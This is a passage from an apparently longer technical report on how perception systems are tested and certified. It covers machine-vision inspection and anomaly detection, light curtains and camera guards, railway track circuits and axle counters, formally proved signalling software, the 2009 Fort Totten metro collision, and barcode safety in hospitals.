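*A Vision-Controlled Robot for Part Transfer* (Holland, Rossol and colleagues, 1980) describes a robot that used such a system to pick up parts lying at random on a moving belt in "a visually noisy environment". *Vision system sorts castings at General Motors Canada* (Baumann and Wilmshurst, 1982) reports the first production installation, at a foundry in St. Catharines, Ontario. With three robots, the system sorted up to six different castings at up to 1,400 an hour. That was fast enough for production, but these figures don't measure how often the system picked the wrong casting.

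By 1982, according to NIST, the more sophisticated commercial systems tended to use variations of the SRI module. Most commercial systems still needed special lighting.

### Testing an inspection station

Factories test a measuring station with reference parts already measured by a more accurate method, often on a coordinate measuring machine. In *An inspection technology of inner surface of the fine hole* (2023), such a comparison gave a standard deviation of about 10 µm, on features that included holes 0.1 mm wide.

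A *repeatability and reproducibility study* measures how much the results vary. Repeatability is the variation when one person repeatedly measures the same part under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the variation between people, shifts or stations. Typically, three operators each measure ten parts two or three times. The analyst combines the two kinds of variation into one standard deviation σ and divides 6σ by the width of the tolerance. A common rule of thumb in the car industry is to accept a ratio below 10% and reject one above 30%.

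If the washer station's whole uncertainty of 6 µm appeared as variation, the ratio would be 36 µm out of 100 µm, or 36%, and the station would fail. Narrowing the view to 40 mm would halve the pixel size and reduce the ratio to about 28%. The study cannot reveal an error that is the same in every measurement, such as one caused by a wrong conversion factor.

Operators can use the same reference parts during production to check that the assumptions about the environment still hold. If a washer of known size measures 20 µm too wide at the start of a shift, the lamp, lens or program has changed, and the operator can stop the line before finding out which.

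Factories measure two error rates for pass-or-fail inspection. The *escape rate* is the share of defective parts that pass, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of good parts that fail. Escape rates are hard to measure because defective parts are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% escape, a factory needs to test about 300 defective parts and catch every one. Engineers often save defective parts for this purpose or deliberately damage good ones, but a scratch made with a tool may be easier to detect than one that occurs in production.

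### False alarms on circuit boards

Circuit-board factories use limits set by test engineers on a large scale. After soldering, a machine photographs each board and measures, for example, how far a component has shifted or turned. A person then re-examines anything outside the limits. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) analyses data from such inspections, in which about 99% of the flagged items were false alarms.

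An inspection machine can judge 99% of good solder joints correctly and still have 99% of its alarms be false. Suppose one joint in 10,000 is defective and the machine's limits wrongly flag 1% of the good ones. Among a million joints, it then flags at most 100 defective joints and about 10,000 good ones. Factories tolerate these false alarms because a missed defect costs much more than a second inspection.

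Pfab and Rothering trained several models to dismiss false calls using the measurements rather than the photographs. They aimed to remove at least 40% of the false calls and let through no more than 1% of the real defects. Two models met both targets on average when the test data came from the same period as the training data. On data from five successive later periods, they let through 5% to 15% of the real defects. The measurements had changed over time, and testing on a random split of the earlier data had not revealed this.

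A decline in such a filter's accuracy is also hard to notice, because nobody looks at the joints it dismisses. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023), about sensors for a particle detector at CERN, describes a partial remedy. A learned program cleared 85% of the images without human inspection. Inspectors saw the images it had flagged, mixed with a 10% sample of those it had classified as normal. Mixing in the sample let them find some of the defects the program had missed and made them less likely to accept every alarm out of habit.

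### Defects nobody listed

A written limit requires a measurable feature, which surface damage often lacks. *Prospects For Industrial Vision*, a 1978 SRI paper, attributed the limitations of industrial systems to poor descriptions of reflectance, texture and three-dimensional form.

Hand-defined rules can detect some scratches. Vanderbrug and Nagel describe a Hitachi machine that inspected relay contacts under light from directly above, searching small windows for chains of bright pixels. This rule suits a small, smooth contact, but on brushed metal it could mistake the normal grain for scratches, since the grain also consists of thin lines. Better lighting sometimes helps. *Dark-field* lighting arrives at such a low angle that a smooth surface reflects it away from the camera, and only scratches and specks appear bright.

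However, harmless dust also shines, and *Pseudo vs. True Defect Classification in Printed Circuits Boards using Wavelet Features* (2013) reports that conventional board inspection had some success with obvious defects, such as bumps and short circuits, but could not reliably judge dust or oxidation. Natural materials such as walnuts are even harder to inspect, because no drawing specifies how their surface should look. Engineers can also write rules only for defects they have thought of, and they may not have thought of some, such as a hair in a fruit jelly.

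In *anomaly detection*, a program learns what normal products look like from defect-free images and flags whatever differs too much from them, so no one has to list the defects. The standard test is MVTec AD, which the German machine-vision company MVTec published in 2019. According to *Multi-AD* (2026), it contains 5,354 images of five textures (such as leather and wood) and ten kinds of object (such as screws and hazelnuts), with 73 types of defect.

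Learned programs score almost perfectly on that test. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained one that scored 99.7, meaning it rated a random defective image as more abnormal than a random good one 99.7% of the time. Guessing would score 50. When they trained and tested the same method on a newer collection, MVTec AD 2, it scored 63.4.

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, had designed the new collection to be harder. Its eight categories include transparent, overlapping and highly variable products and very small defects, and some of the test images have different lighting from the training images. In May 2026, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, improved on the best results from the previous year's competition. Their program compares each small area of an image with a stored collection of normal areas.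 Its scores for outlining defects were:

| Category | Lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Rice | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Vials | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Sheet metal | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Wall plugs | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Cans | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Average of all eight | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The score, called F1, combines the share of defective pixels that the program finds with the share of its flagged pixels that are defective. A program that found every defect but drew each one at twice its true area would score 67%, so an average of 57% doesn't mean the program misses 43% of defects. The score for cans is still very poor. In the public test images, some defects on cans are barely visible to people.

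Learned detectors also benefit from controlled conditions. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD that replaces the plain backgrounds with random textures. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, although the products and their defects were the same. *ISP-AD*, which presents a collection of defects from a factory floor, warns that most public test images come from nearly ideal conditions and so make detectors look more useful than they are.

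### Where rules remain

Factories still use written rules to measure dimensions, count parts, and check that a component is present and correctly placed. The engineering drawing already specifies what is acceptable for these tasks, and the factory can start without a collection of images. An engineer can calculate the uncertainty in advance, as with the washer, and can see which measurement failed when the station rejects a part. New rule-based methods still appear. *A Corner-Analysis-Based Method for Dimensional Inspection and Defect Detection of Glass Chamfers*, for example, analyses the corners of a glass edge, and notes that conventional and learned methods are both widely used for surface inspection.

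The two approaches also miss different things. Roming and colleagues' program found tiny defects in rice and walnuts but had trouble with missing parts, including an empty vial. If the light and position are fixed, a simple rule is enough to check that something is present. In the 1970s, Bell Laboratories built a prototype that checked telephone-wire connectors for sealant by shining light through them and measuring the average brightness in a few marked areas. A similar rule, with brightness limits set for a full vial, could catch the empty one.

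## Certified safety equipment: light curtains and train detection

A light curtain keeps hands out of a running press by stopping it when anything opaque blocks one of the curtain's beams, a rule even simpler than the brightness check for a full vial. Railway engineers detect a train by the electrical connection its wheels make between the two rails. Engineers don't have to define what a hand or a train looks like, because a technician can produce and measure a blocked beam or a connection between rails.

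### A rod in place of a hand

The beams run from a strip of emitters, usually infrared, on one side of the opening to a strip of receivers on the other. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the light-curtain standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2023) reproduces. The standard specifies a test rod to stand in for a hand, an opaque cylinder at least 150 mm long and no thicker than the resolution the manufacturer claims. The curtain must switch its outputs off and keep them off while the rod is in its field, whether the rod is stationary at any place and angle or moving at up to 1.6 metres per second.

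In the simplest design the beams are narrow, parallel and evenly spaced, and the resolution follows from geometry. If the centres of the beams are a distance P apart and each lens has diameter ø, the thinnest rod that always covers at least one whole beam has diameter

d = P + ø.

In the worst position, the rod covers all of one beam except its top edge. To be detected, it then has to reach the bottom edge of the next beam down, so its diameter must be at least P + ø, the beam spacing plus the lens diameter. With 6 mm lenses spaced 8 mm apart center to center, the resolution is 14 mm, roughly the thickness of a finger.

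Testers also move a real rod slowly across the beams at 45° and 90°, near each end of the field and in the middle. They repeat the test at full speed and wherever they suspect a weak spot from analyzing the optics. They use the geometry of the beams to infer the results for positions in between. For designs without such simple beams, the manufacturer has to trace light rays through a computer model and check the model against measurements.

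A light curtain reacts the same way to a finger, a sleeve and a dropped glove. If its job is to detect hands, stopping for a glove is a false accept, but it interrupts production for only a few seconds. The designer can therefore use a definition that covers far more than hands, as long as it covers every hand.

### Faults inside the curtain

The machine may run only while it receives an "on" signal from the curtain. A cut cable, a dead emitter or a power failure removes the signal and stops the machine. Engineers call this behaviour *fail-safe*. However, a fault can leave an output stuck on, so the better classes of curtain, Types 3 and 4, have at least two outputs.

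The types differ mainly in how they respond to faults. A Type 2 curtain relies on periodic tests. According to *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, published by the sensor manufacturer Leuze, a Type 4 curtain that loses its detection capability because of a single fault must lock its outputs off within its normal response time. In a Type 3 curtain, a fault that weakens detection may go unnoticed for five seconds, or until an event such as the next interruption of the beams.

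Leuze matches Type 4 light curtains to the classes PL e and SIL 3 in the general standards for safety electronics. Both classes allow less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours of operation, which is about 1,100 years. A factory group running a thousand of these curtains day and night could therefore expect up to one dangerous failure about every fourteen months.

Engineers calculate such a rate, rather than waiting to observe it, from the failure rates of the components and the share of faults that the self-tests catch. For example, if a component fails dangerously once in a million hours and the tests catch 99% of those failures in time, it contributes one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. The calculation covers broken electronics, but not a worker who reaches over the top of the curtain.

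According to *EN/IEC 61496*, a guide from the manufacturer Pilz, an independent body must examine each type of light curtain. The tests cover heat, humidity, vibration, electrical interference and outside light. Examiners also track changes to parts. In a report on a curtain with 14 mm resolution, the German testing company TÜV SÜD (2024) listed the reversal of a change to an alternative photodiode as the reason for a new revision.

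### How far away to put it

A curtain protects a hand only if the machine stops before the hand arrives. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula for the distance between curtain and danger point:

S = K × T + D + Z.

K is the speed of approach, 2,000 mm per second for an arm or 1,600 for someone walking. T is the time from when the beam is interrupted until the machine stops, D is how far a body part can reach through the curtain before it blocks a beam, and Z covers extras such as measurement error. The distance must be at least 100 mm.

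Suppose a press takes 150 milliseconds to stop and a curtain with 14 mm resolution responds in 7. That is about the response time of a curtain in Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards*. For resolutions between 14 and 40 mm, D is 8(d − 14), so here it is zero. If Z is also zero, then

S = 2,000 × 0.157 = 314 mm.

A cheaper curtain with 30 mm resolution would let fingers through before it reacts, so D would be 128 mm and the curtain would have to be 442 mm from the hazard.

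T depends on the machine's brakes as well as the curtain. If wear increases the stopping time from 150 to 200 milliseconds, the hand can travel 100 mm further before the press stops, and a curtain at 314 mm is too close. The curtain can't detect this, so somebody has to keep measuring the stopping time. Pilz's guide tells engineers to use the highest of ten measurements.

The formula assumes an arm speed of 2 metres per second, while the rod test assumes 1.6. The difference probably matters little for a fast curtain, because even at 2 metres per second, a 150 mm rod passing lengthwise through the field blocks the light for 75 milliseconds, ten times as long as this curtain needs. Running, jumping and falling matter more. The International Organization for Standardization, in the earlier edition of its positioning standard (ISO, 2010), described its speeds as proven in practical experience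 but left out these movements, so someone who trips towards the press may reach it before it stops.

### Getting past the light

If light from a beam spreads sideways and reflects off a shiny surface beside the curtain, it can still reach the receiver when a hand blocks the direct path. The standard therefore requires a Type 4 curtain to send and accept light only within 2.5° of its axis at three metres. At that range, a surface at least 131 mm from the beams cannot cause a dangerous failure. With the same angle at ten metres, the gap must be about 440 mm. An installer can check the gap with a ruler, but it is lost if someone later leans a sheet of polished steel beside the curtain.

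Some light curtains have emitters and receivers on the same side and a reflector opposite. A worker's reflective jacket could send the light back in place of the reflector, so testers must try these curtains with rods covered in reflective safety material, mirror-like metal and a white surface.

People can also reach over the field, crawl under it, or pass through it and stand between the curtain and the machine. In the last case, the beams are clear again and the machine could restart with someone inside. A common solution is a restart lock, which keeps the machine off until someone presses a button outside the danger area. The person pressing it has to look for anyone still inside, so the system still relies on a human to recognise people.

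When pallets have to pass through a light curtain but workers must not, a common method is *muting*, which briefly switches the curtain off when other sensors detect a pallet in the expected place. Those sensors have to distinguish pallets from people, which a curtain without muting doesn't have to do. Engineers make this easier with a narrow entrance and a fixed sequence of sensor signals, but a person riding on the pallet may still get through.

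Workers sometimes bypass guards on purpose. *3D detection zone* (2026), published by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, describes a virtual-reality study in which people worked beside a simulated robot. Cautious people kept extra distance from the robot's protected zone. Others took shorter routes and accepted interruptions that did not slow them down much. DGUV recommends making the zone as small as safety allows, because unnecessary stops give people a reason to bypass it. The study does not show how often workers in real factories bypass guards.

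### A camera and a checkerboard

A camera can work like a light curtain if it is pointed at a known pattern. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a technical specification in the same series as the light-curtain standard, covers devices with one camera, their own lighting and a fixed regular pattern, such as a checkerboard on the floor. The device switches off its outputs when anything hides part of the pattern. The program needs no information about the object's shape, surface or position.

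The line of sight from the camera to each square of the pattern acts like a beam. These lines fill a pyramid with the camera at the top and the pattern at the bottom, and an object anywhere inside it blocks some of them. Ian Horswill's robot Polly similarly treated any break in the blank carpet as an obstacle. In the certified device the maker supplies the pattern, so the background is part of the tested equipment.

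A black object on a black square would be hard to see. In the specification's example, the smallest object to be detected should be at least three times as wide as a square. An object that wide covers squares of both colours, so a surface of one colour can't match everything behind it. Testers have to consider test pieces in black, white and reflective material, plus any other surface that an analysis shows to be difficult. They use cylinders to represent fingers and hands, tapered shapes for arms and legs, and a ball 200 mm wide for a whole body.

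The device has to work normally with 100 to 1,500 lux on the pattern, even when a shadow less than half as bright as its surroundings falls across the pattern. At 50 and 3,000 lux, the device may stop the machine unnecessarily, but it must still detect the test piece. Testers also shine a laser pointer into the lens, and they leave a test piece for 96 hours where it contrasts least with the pattern to check that the program doesn't gradually come to treat it as part of the background.

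The list of internal faults includes pixels stuck on or off and a camera that keeps sending the same image. A repeated image is particularly dangerous because it could show an undisturbed checkerboard while someone walks across the real one. If dirt weakens detection, the machine must stop within five seconds.

However, the specification leaves the exact test procedures for dirt, damage to the pattern and deliberate interference to be developed later. It covers only Type 3 devices, and according to the specification, Type 4 would need further definitions, requirements and tests. It also calls for manufacturers to describe ways to keep spare pieces of the pattern out of workers' reach. A worker who held a matching checkerboard over his arm could hide the arm from the program, so the guarantee depends on the attachment assumption that the pattern is only where the designer put it.

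The German sensor maker SICK has sold a safety camera, the V300, which sits in the corner of an opening and monitors reflective tape along the opposite edges. The tape has to stay clean and visible, which is hard on a busy factory floor. There seem to be no public figures on how many factories use such cameras.

Cameras and scanners that measure distance don't need a pattern. They detect any object inside a chosen volume, for example a cylinder around a robot. DGUV calculates how far from the robot's reach the edge of that volume should be, assuming a response time of 0.3 seconds, a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second and a position error of 50 mm:

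| Smallest object detected | Reach before detection | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

The last column also includes the object's size, because the object may have to be completely inside the volume before the device detects it. The big jump is between 55 and 70 mm. At 55 mm the device can detect an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get through unnoticed. At 70 mm it may miss the whole arm.

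A device that detects smaller objects can stand closer to the robot, but its zone then has to be taller, or people could reach the robot over the top. IEC recommends a height of at least 2,400 mm for devices that detect objects of 55 mm or less, and 1,400 mm for coarser ones. DGUV's worked examples are consistent with this, but its list of recommendations swaps the two heights. An engineer who followed only the list could make the zone for a 55 mm device a metre too low, and would find the error by applying the formula for reaching over the zone, but not by testing the camera.

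### Detecting a train

Railways divide their tracks into sections and try to keep trains out of any section that already contains one. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Washington's metro detected trains with *track circuits*. A transmitter sends an electrical signal into the rails at one end of a section, and a receiver picks it up at the other. The signal holds up a relay, which marks the section as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and marks the section as occupied.

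A power failure or a broken wire also makes the relay drop. To test the circuit, technicians connect the rails with a 0.06-ohm cable, which stands in for a set of wheels just as the rod stands in for a finger.

Real wheels don't always make such good contact. Rust builds up on rails that trains seldom use, and passing wheels can crush fallen leaves into a hard insulating film. If the film creates too much resistance between wheel and rail, enough of the signal may still reach the relay to keep it energized. A circuit that passes the 0.06-ohm test can therefore miss a train on dirty rails. Railways clean the rails, and some fit trains with equipment that helps break down the film.

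An *axle counter* avoids this problem because it doesn't use the rails as wires. Sensors at each end of a section detect when a passing metal wheel disturbs a magnetic field, and pairs of sensors show the wheel's direction. The section is empty when as many axles have left as have entered. If a train enters with 24 axles and the counter records only 23 leaving, the section stays blocked until someone resets the counter. Resetting it while a train is still inside would be dangerous, so railways need strict rules for who may do it.

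Counting errors can also be dangerous in rarer cases. Suppose a train with 24 axles enters a section and the counter records only 20. If the last carriage, which has four axles, then breaks loose and stays behind, 20 axles leave and the section appears empty while the carriage is still in it.

Neither device gives a train's exact position within the section, so many railways add *balises*, transponders fixed between the rails. A passing train powers the balise by radio and receives a message identifying that balise, much as a robot reads an AprilTag. The train then measures how far it travels from there. The European Train Control System (ETCS) allows an error of 5 metres plus 5% of that distance, so one kilometre after the last balise the train could be up to 55 metres from its calculated position, and the program has to account for the whole range. If a crew installs a balise in the wrong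 place, the train can detect the mistake when the distance from the previous balise doesn't match the train's data.

### What the signalling software has to prove

The software's main safety requirement can be written in a few symbols. Let O be the set of sections that really contain another train, R the set that the equipment reports as occupied, and A the set that a train has permission to enter. The equipment has to ensure that O ⊆ R, so that it reports every occupied section. The software has to ensure that A ∩ R = ∅, so that no permission includes a reported section. Together they give

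A ∩ O = ∅.

No train then gets permission to enter a section that another train occupies. A complete specification must also prevent two trains from getting permission for the same section and ensure that each train can stop before its permission ends. None of these requirements refers to what a train looks like. The specification has the same structure as the perception contracts for cars, with O ⊆ R as the conformance condition.

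The *B method*, which dates from the late 1980s, lets programmers prove the software's half of the argument. They start with a short mathematical model containing variables, such as A and R, and a property that must always hold, such as A ∩ R = ∅. Then they write the operations that change the variables, such as adding a section s to A on the condition that s is not in R. They have to prove that if A and R had no section in common before this operation, they have none after it. The proof succeeds here, but without the condition it would fail and expose the mistake.

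The model uses sets, so a train's computer can't run it directly. The programmers replace it step by step with more detailed versions, for example by storing R as a list of true-or-false values. At each step they prove that the new version does only what the previous one allows. The last version is simple enough to translate into an ordinary programming language.

The best-known example is line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes the project. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), the programmers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. The proofs required about 29,000 lemmas, or small theorems. Nobody found a bug in the software after the proofs were complete, either in testing or in operation.

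CLEARSY, the company that makes the proof tool, still cites this record. Its *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an official of the Paris transport operator RATP, who recalls software that was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY has an interest in the story, and a report of "no bugs" does not give a failure rate per hour. But the trains have run for more than 25 years, and a serious mistake in the software that keeps them apart would probably have become known.

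The proof does not cover everything the software depends on. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* says the proof of a later system, also developed with B, guarantees correct behaviour only if the system's components do not fail. The software also needs a correct description of the railway. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, describes the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, whose control software Siemens had developed and proved with B. The proofs relied on assumptions about how the tracks connect. If the data left out a junction, the proof would still be valid but would not apply to the actual network, so the assumptions had to be checked separately. Leuschel and colleagues did this with a program called ProB.

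### The train that disappeared

The assumption that the equipment reports every train proved wrong on 22 June 2009 near Fort Totten station in Washington. A metro train ran into the back of a stopped train that the equipment had not reported, and nine people died.

Five days earlier, a crew had replaced the part that feeds the signal into the rails on a 225-metre section. To make the track circuit work, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. NTSB investigators found that at 55% the transmitter's amplifier produced stray pulses, which travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver. The pulses were similar enough to the proper signal to keep the relay energized, so the circuit reported the section empty even with a train on it. The fault was hard to predict because the circuit detected trains at both 30% and 60% in the investigators' tests.

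A shiny panel beside a light curtain causes the same kind of failure. In both cases the signal reaches the receiver by a path that the hand or train doesn't block.

The circuit failed to detect almost every train for five days. An undetected train received no speed command, and its controls treated this as a command to stop. Normally the train coasted into the next section, where another circuit detected it. On 22 June, a train that had been slowing behind another one stopped completely inside the faulty section. The next train first received a command to stop, but about 39 seconds later the command changed to 55 miles per hour.

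Proving the control software correct wouldn't have prevented this, because the software was following its specification when it sent the train into a section that the equipment reported as empty.

A better test might have revealed the fault. When investigators connected the rails near the transmitter after the accident, the track circuit detected the connection. In the middle of the section, it failed to detect even a wire with almost no resistance. Technicians believed that their quarterly check required a test only near the transmitter. The metro had introduced a test in the middle after two near-collisions in 2005, when drivers stopped about 15 and 6 metres short of trains that a track circuit had missed. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the new procedure. The leader of the crew that installed the part said that the crew had tested three points successfully, but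 investigators could not confirm this from the recorded data.

The metro also had a program that searched its records for missed trains. It looked for sections that became empty less than three seconds after the next section became occupied, because even a short train can't leave a section that quickly. Its developers had recommended running it once a month, but a manager could find no record that anyone did. Control room alarms were little help, because about 3,000 a week indicated that a circuit had failed to show a train, and the system deleted them automatically if nobody responded within a minute.

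### Keeping people out

A track circuit can't detect a person, a bicycle or a fallen tree, because none of them conducts electricity between the rails well enough. Railways therefore try to keep them off the track. On line 14, walls along the platform edge have doors that open only when a train is standing there.

An inspector can check, without having to recognise anyone, that these walls have no gaps and that their doors lock. But the walls protect only the platforms. Tunnels keep most people off the rest of line 14, while a railway in the open needs fences, which trespassers can climb. A level crossing has to let people onto the track, so it needs barriers, warning lights and often another detector for stuck vehicles.

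Factories fence off most sides of a machine and put a light curtain on the side where workers load parts. Each gate in the fence usually has a switch that stops the machine when the gate opens. The switch detects a small actuator on the gate, so a worker can defeat it by putting a spare actuator in the switch and leaving the gate open. Manufacturers make this harder by giving each actuator its own code, but a worker can still unscrew the right actuator from the gate and use that.

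Excluding people is much harder on ordinary roads, which pedestrians are allowed to use. Radio signals don't solve this, because most pedestrians don't carry a transmitter that cars can detect.

### What a camera would have to match

These devices use little machine vision, but they show that engineers can certify a perception system without defining the thing they want to detect. The engineers choose a physical event that every dangerous case is supposed to cause, find the smallest version of it that the device must detect, and make a test object such as the rod or the cable. They then show that the device reacts to that object everywhere in its field within a fixed time, and that faults in the device stop the machine.

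A camera that monitors a known pattern can meet such requirements, at least for Type 3. With a learned detector, the hardest step is finding a suitable test object. In a light curtain test, a 14 mm rod can represent every thicker opaque object because a thicker object blocks at least as much light. But no dummy can represent every pedestrian, because a detector that finds a large person in a dark coat may miss a small person in a pale one.

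Without such an argument, the manufacturer has to rely on statistics. A Type 4 curtain is allowed at most one dangerous hardware failure in ten million hours. If a camera had to meet the same limit for missing people, and people entered the danger zone ten times an hour, it could miss only one entry in a hundred million. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 million entries without a miss, in conditions like those of the real installation. Certification does sometimes accept probabilities. For example, the standard for safety laser scanners sets a minimum probability of detection, which IEC (2025) revised for Type 2 devices. The proofs about runway markings and road signs don't require counting misses, but they don't cover faults such as a frozen picture, which safety engineers would have to handle separately.

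A car also can't safely stop every time its camera detects something in the way. A press can stop for every glove, and a metro train can wait in a tunnel until the section ahead is clear. But a car that brakes hard on a motorway for every plastic bag may cause a crash, so its designers can't define an obstacle as anything that blocks the camera's view of the road.

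## Operating records: barcodes in hospitals and warehouses

Bench tests and certificates describe equipment under planned conditions. In hospitals and warehouses, printed codes have to work every day among busy staff, wet wristbands and fallen boxes. Records from these places show what the codes achieve and how often people stop maintaining the conditions the codes need.

### Medication errors before and after

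Hospitals that use barcodes for medicines put them on each packet and on the patient's wristband. The nurse scans both before giving a dose. A computer then looks up the patient's prescriptions and warns the nurse if the drug, dose or time is wrong.

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) compared units of an academic hospital before and after they adopted a bar-code system. Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses, and the researchers reviewed 3,082 transcribed orders.

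| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving medicines, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Such errors that could have harmed the patient | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying orders | 6.1% | 0% |

Early and late doses also became 27% rarer, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

The system combined barcodes with an electronic medication record. The record probably explains the last row, since nobody had to copy orders by hand any more, and may explain part of the improvement in the other two.

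A before-and-after study also can't separate the effect of the new system from the effects of other changes made at about the same time, such as in staffing or training. If the whole hospital was already getting safer, the later measurements would have improved even without barcodes.

### Ten years of specimens

A hospital in Taiwan kept records that show how much this can matter. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions*, counted blood samples and other specimens whose label was missing, didn't match the request form, or named the wrong patient. The hospital made several changes over ten years, and they compared the year before each change with the year after:

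| Change | Department | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on relabelling, April 2006 | Emergency | 415 | 102 |
| Ban on relabelling, April 2006 | Wards | 524 | 279 |
| Barcode scanning, August 2007 | Emergency | 64 | 14 |
| Automatic tube labelling, June 2009 | Outpatients | 18 | 11 |
| Barcode scanning, September 2010 | Wards | 185 | 127 |

The laboratory's first change was only a rule against relabeling specimens that arrived mislabeled or unlabeled, unless they were irreplaceable. This reduced the error rate in the emergency department by 76%, almost as much as the 78% reduction after barcode scanning began.

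Errors were still falling when the scanners arrived. The emergency department had 102 errors in the year to March 2007 and 64 in the year to July 2007. On the wards, errors fell from 279 to 185 a year between the ban and the arrival of the scanners, though none of the listed changes took place there.

Scanning probably helped in the emergency department, where errors dropped from 18 in the first quarter of 2007 to 2 in the fourth. The ward figures may understate its effect, because the hospital needed a year to equip about 300 nursing stations. The outpatient result could easily be due to chance.

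*Wrong blood in tube* errors, where the label and the request form agree but the blood is another patient's, rose from 5% of recorded errors in 2006 to 64% in 2014, or about 37 of that year's 58. The hospital recorded 1,023 errors of all kinds in 2005, so if 2006 had no more, at most about 51 were wrong blood in tube. The number of these errors therefore fell much less than the total, if it fell at all, although the hospital was handling nearly twice as many specimens by 2014.

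A laboratory can spot a missing label when the tube arrives, but a tube with the wrong patient's blood looks normal and its barcode scans correctly. The attachment assumption, that the label is on the thing it names, has failed. Staff usually discover the error only when a test result doesn't fit the patient, so they probably miss some cases.

American hospitals have reported similar improvements. *Effectiveness of barcoding for reducing patient specimen and laboratory testing identification errors* (Snyder, Favoretto and colleagues, 2012) reviews 17 observational studies, almost half of them unpublished, and was funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Errors were about 4.4 times as likely with manual specimen labelling as with barcodes, and 5.9 times as likely with manual entry for tests done near the patient. Errors were less common with barcodes in all 17 studies,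 and according to CDC's *Effective practices for reducing patient specimen and laboratory testing identification errors*, all but three of the results were statistically significant.

A ratio of 4.4 means that hospitals with barcodes had about 77% fewer errors. The Taiwanese emergency department got almost the same reduction from its ban on relabelling. If many of the American hospitals tightened their rules when they bought scanners, pooling their results would not remove the effect of the stricter rules. But all 17 studies found fewer errors with barcodes, so barcodes probably have some effect.

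### Spare wristbands

Barcodes protect patients only if staff scan the right things at the right time. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They followed nurses on their rounds, interviewed staff, and reviewed the computer logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround, with 31 causes.

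Some staff had copied patients' wristband barcodes and stuck the copies on carts, door frames and clipboards. Others wore several patients' codes on their sleeves like bangles. These and other workarounds broke different assumptions:

| What staff did | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the patient's wristband | The code is on the person who gets the medicine |
| Took tablets out of their packets, then scanned the packets | The code is on the medicine |
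| Scanned one packet several times to make up a dose | The other packets contain the same medicine |
| Left the computer cart in the corridor | The nurse notices the warning before giving the medicine |
| Recorded the dose before the patient swallowed it | The record describes what happened |

In all of these cases the scanner can read every barcode correctly and the patient can still get the wrong treatment.

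Decoding matters mainly because unreadable codes lead to workarounds. In one month at four of the hospitals, staff recorded 10.3% of medicines without a confirming scan. For about three quarters of these, the only reason they gave was that the barcode would not scan. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. Staff also had no confirming scan of the patient in 4.2% of cases, more than half of them because the wristband was missing or unreadable. Patients had chewed their wristbands, soaked them or taken them off.

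A missed read from an unreadable wristband does little harm if the nurse then checks the patient's identity by hand. Keeping a clean copy on the cart avoids the missed read but allows a worse error, because the copy will scan even when the nurse is with the wrong patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged medicine label and copied the label from the hospital's ordering system, so the computer compared the order with itself instead of with the medicine. The newsletter also cites a 2021 observational study in which problems with barcoded medicines were still widespread.

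Even at the highest misread rate in Ohio University's bench estimate, a scanner would misread only about one ten-character patient number in 280,000. Staff in the four hospitals gave medicine without a confirmed patient scan about one time in 24. Most of those patients may well have received the right medicine, but a waterproof wristband would probably improve safety more than a barcode with an even lower misread rate.

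The system also caught many mistakes. In one year the four hospitals logged 23,828 warnings after which the user apparently switched to a different drug or patient. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how often the workarounds harmed anyone, so their figures don't show the system's net effect. The nurses also knew someone was watching them and may have taken fewer shortcuts than usual.

Many of the workarounds had understandable reasons. Some carts didn't fit into patients' rooms, and scanning a wristband could mean waking the patient. Koppel and colleagues concluded that following the procedure should nearly always be easier than avoiding it, and that repeating the rules to staff may not help.

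A correct scan can also lead to the wrong drug if the database behind it is wrong. In a 2008 survey, Nebraska pharmacists reported that scanners had matched products to the wrong drug codes (Galt, Fuji and colleagues, 2019, *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*). Only a quarter of the state's pharmacists responded, so their reports show that the fault occurs but not how often.

### Scan4Safety

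England's National Health Service (NHS) tried a broader system through its Scan4Safety programme, which paid six hospital trusts between 2016 and 2019 to put standard codes on patients, products and places. In *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, Lichtner, Irnazarow and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people and analysed 67 documents to study one of the six trusts, which did not include medicines in its programme.

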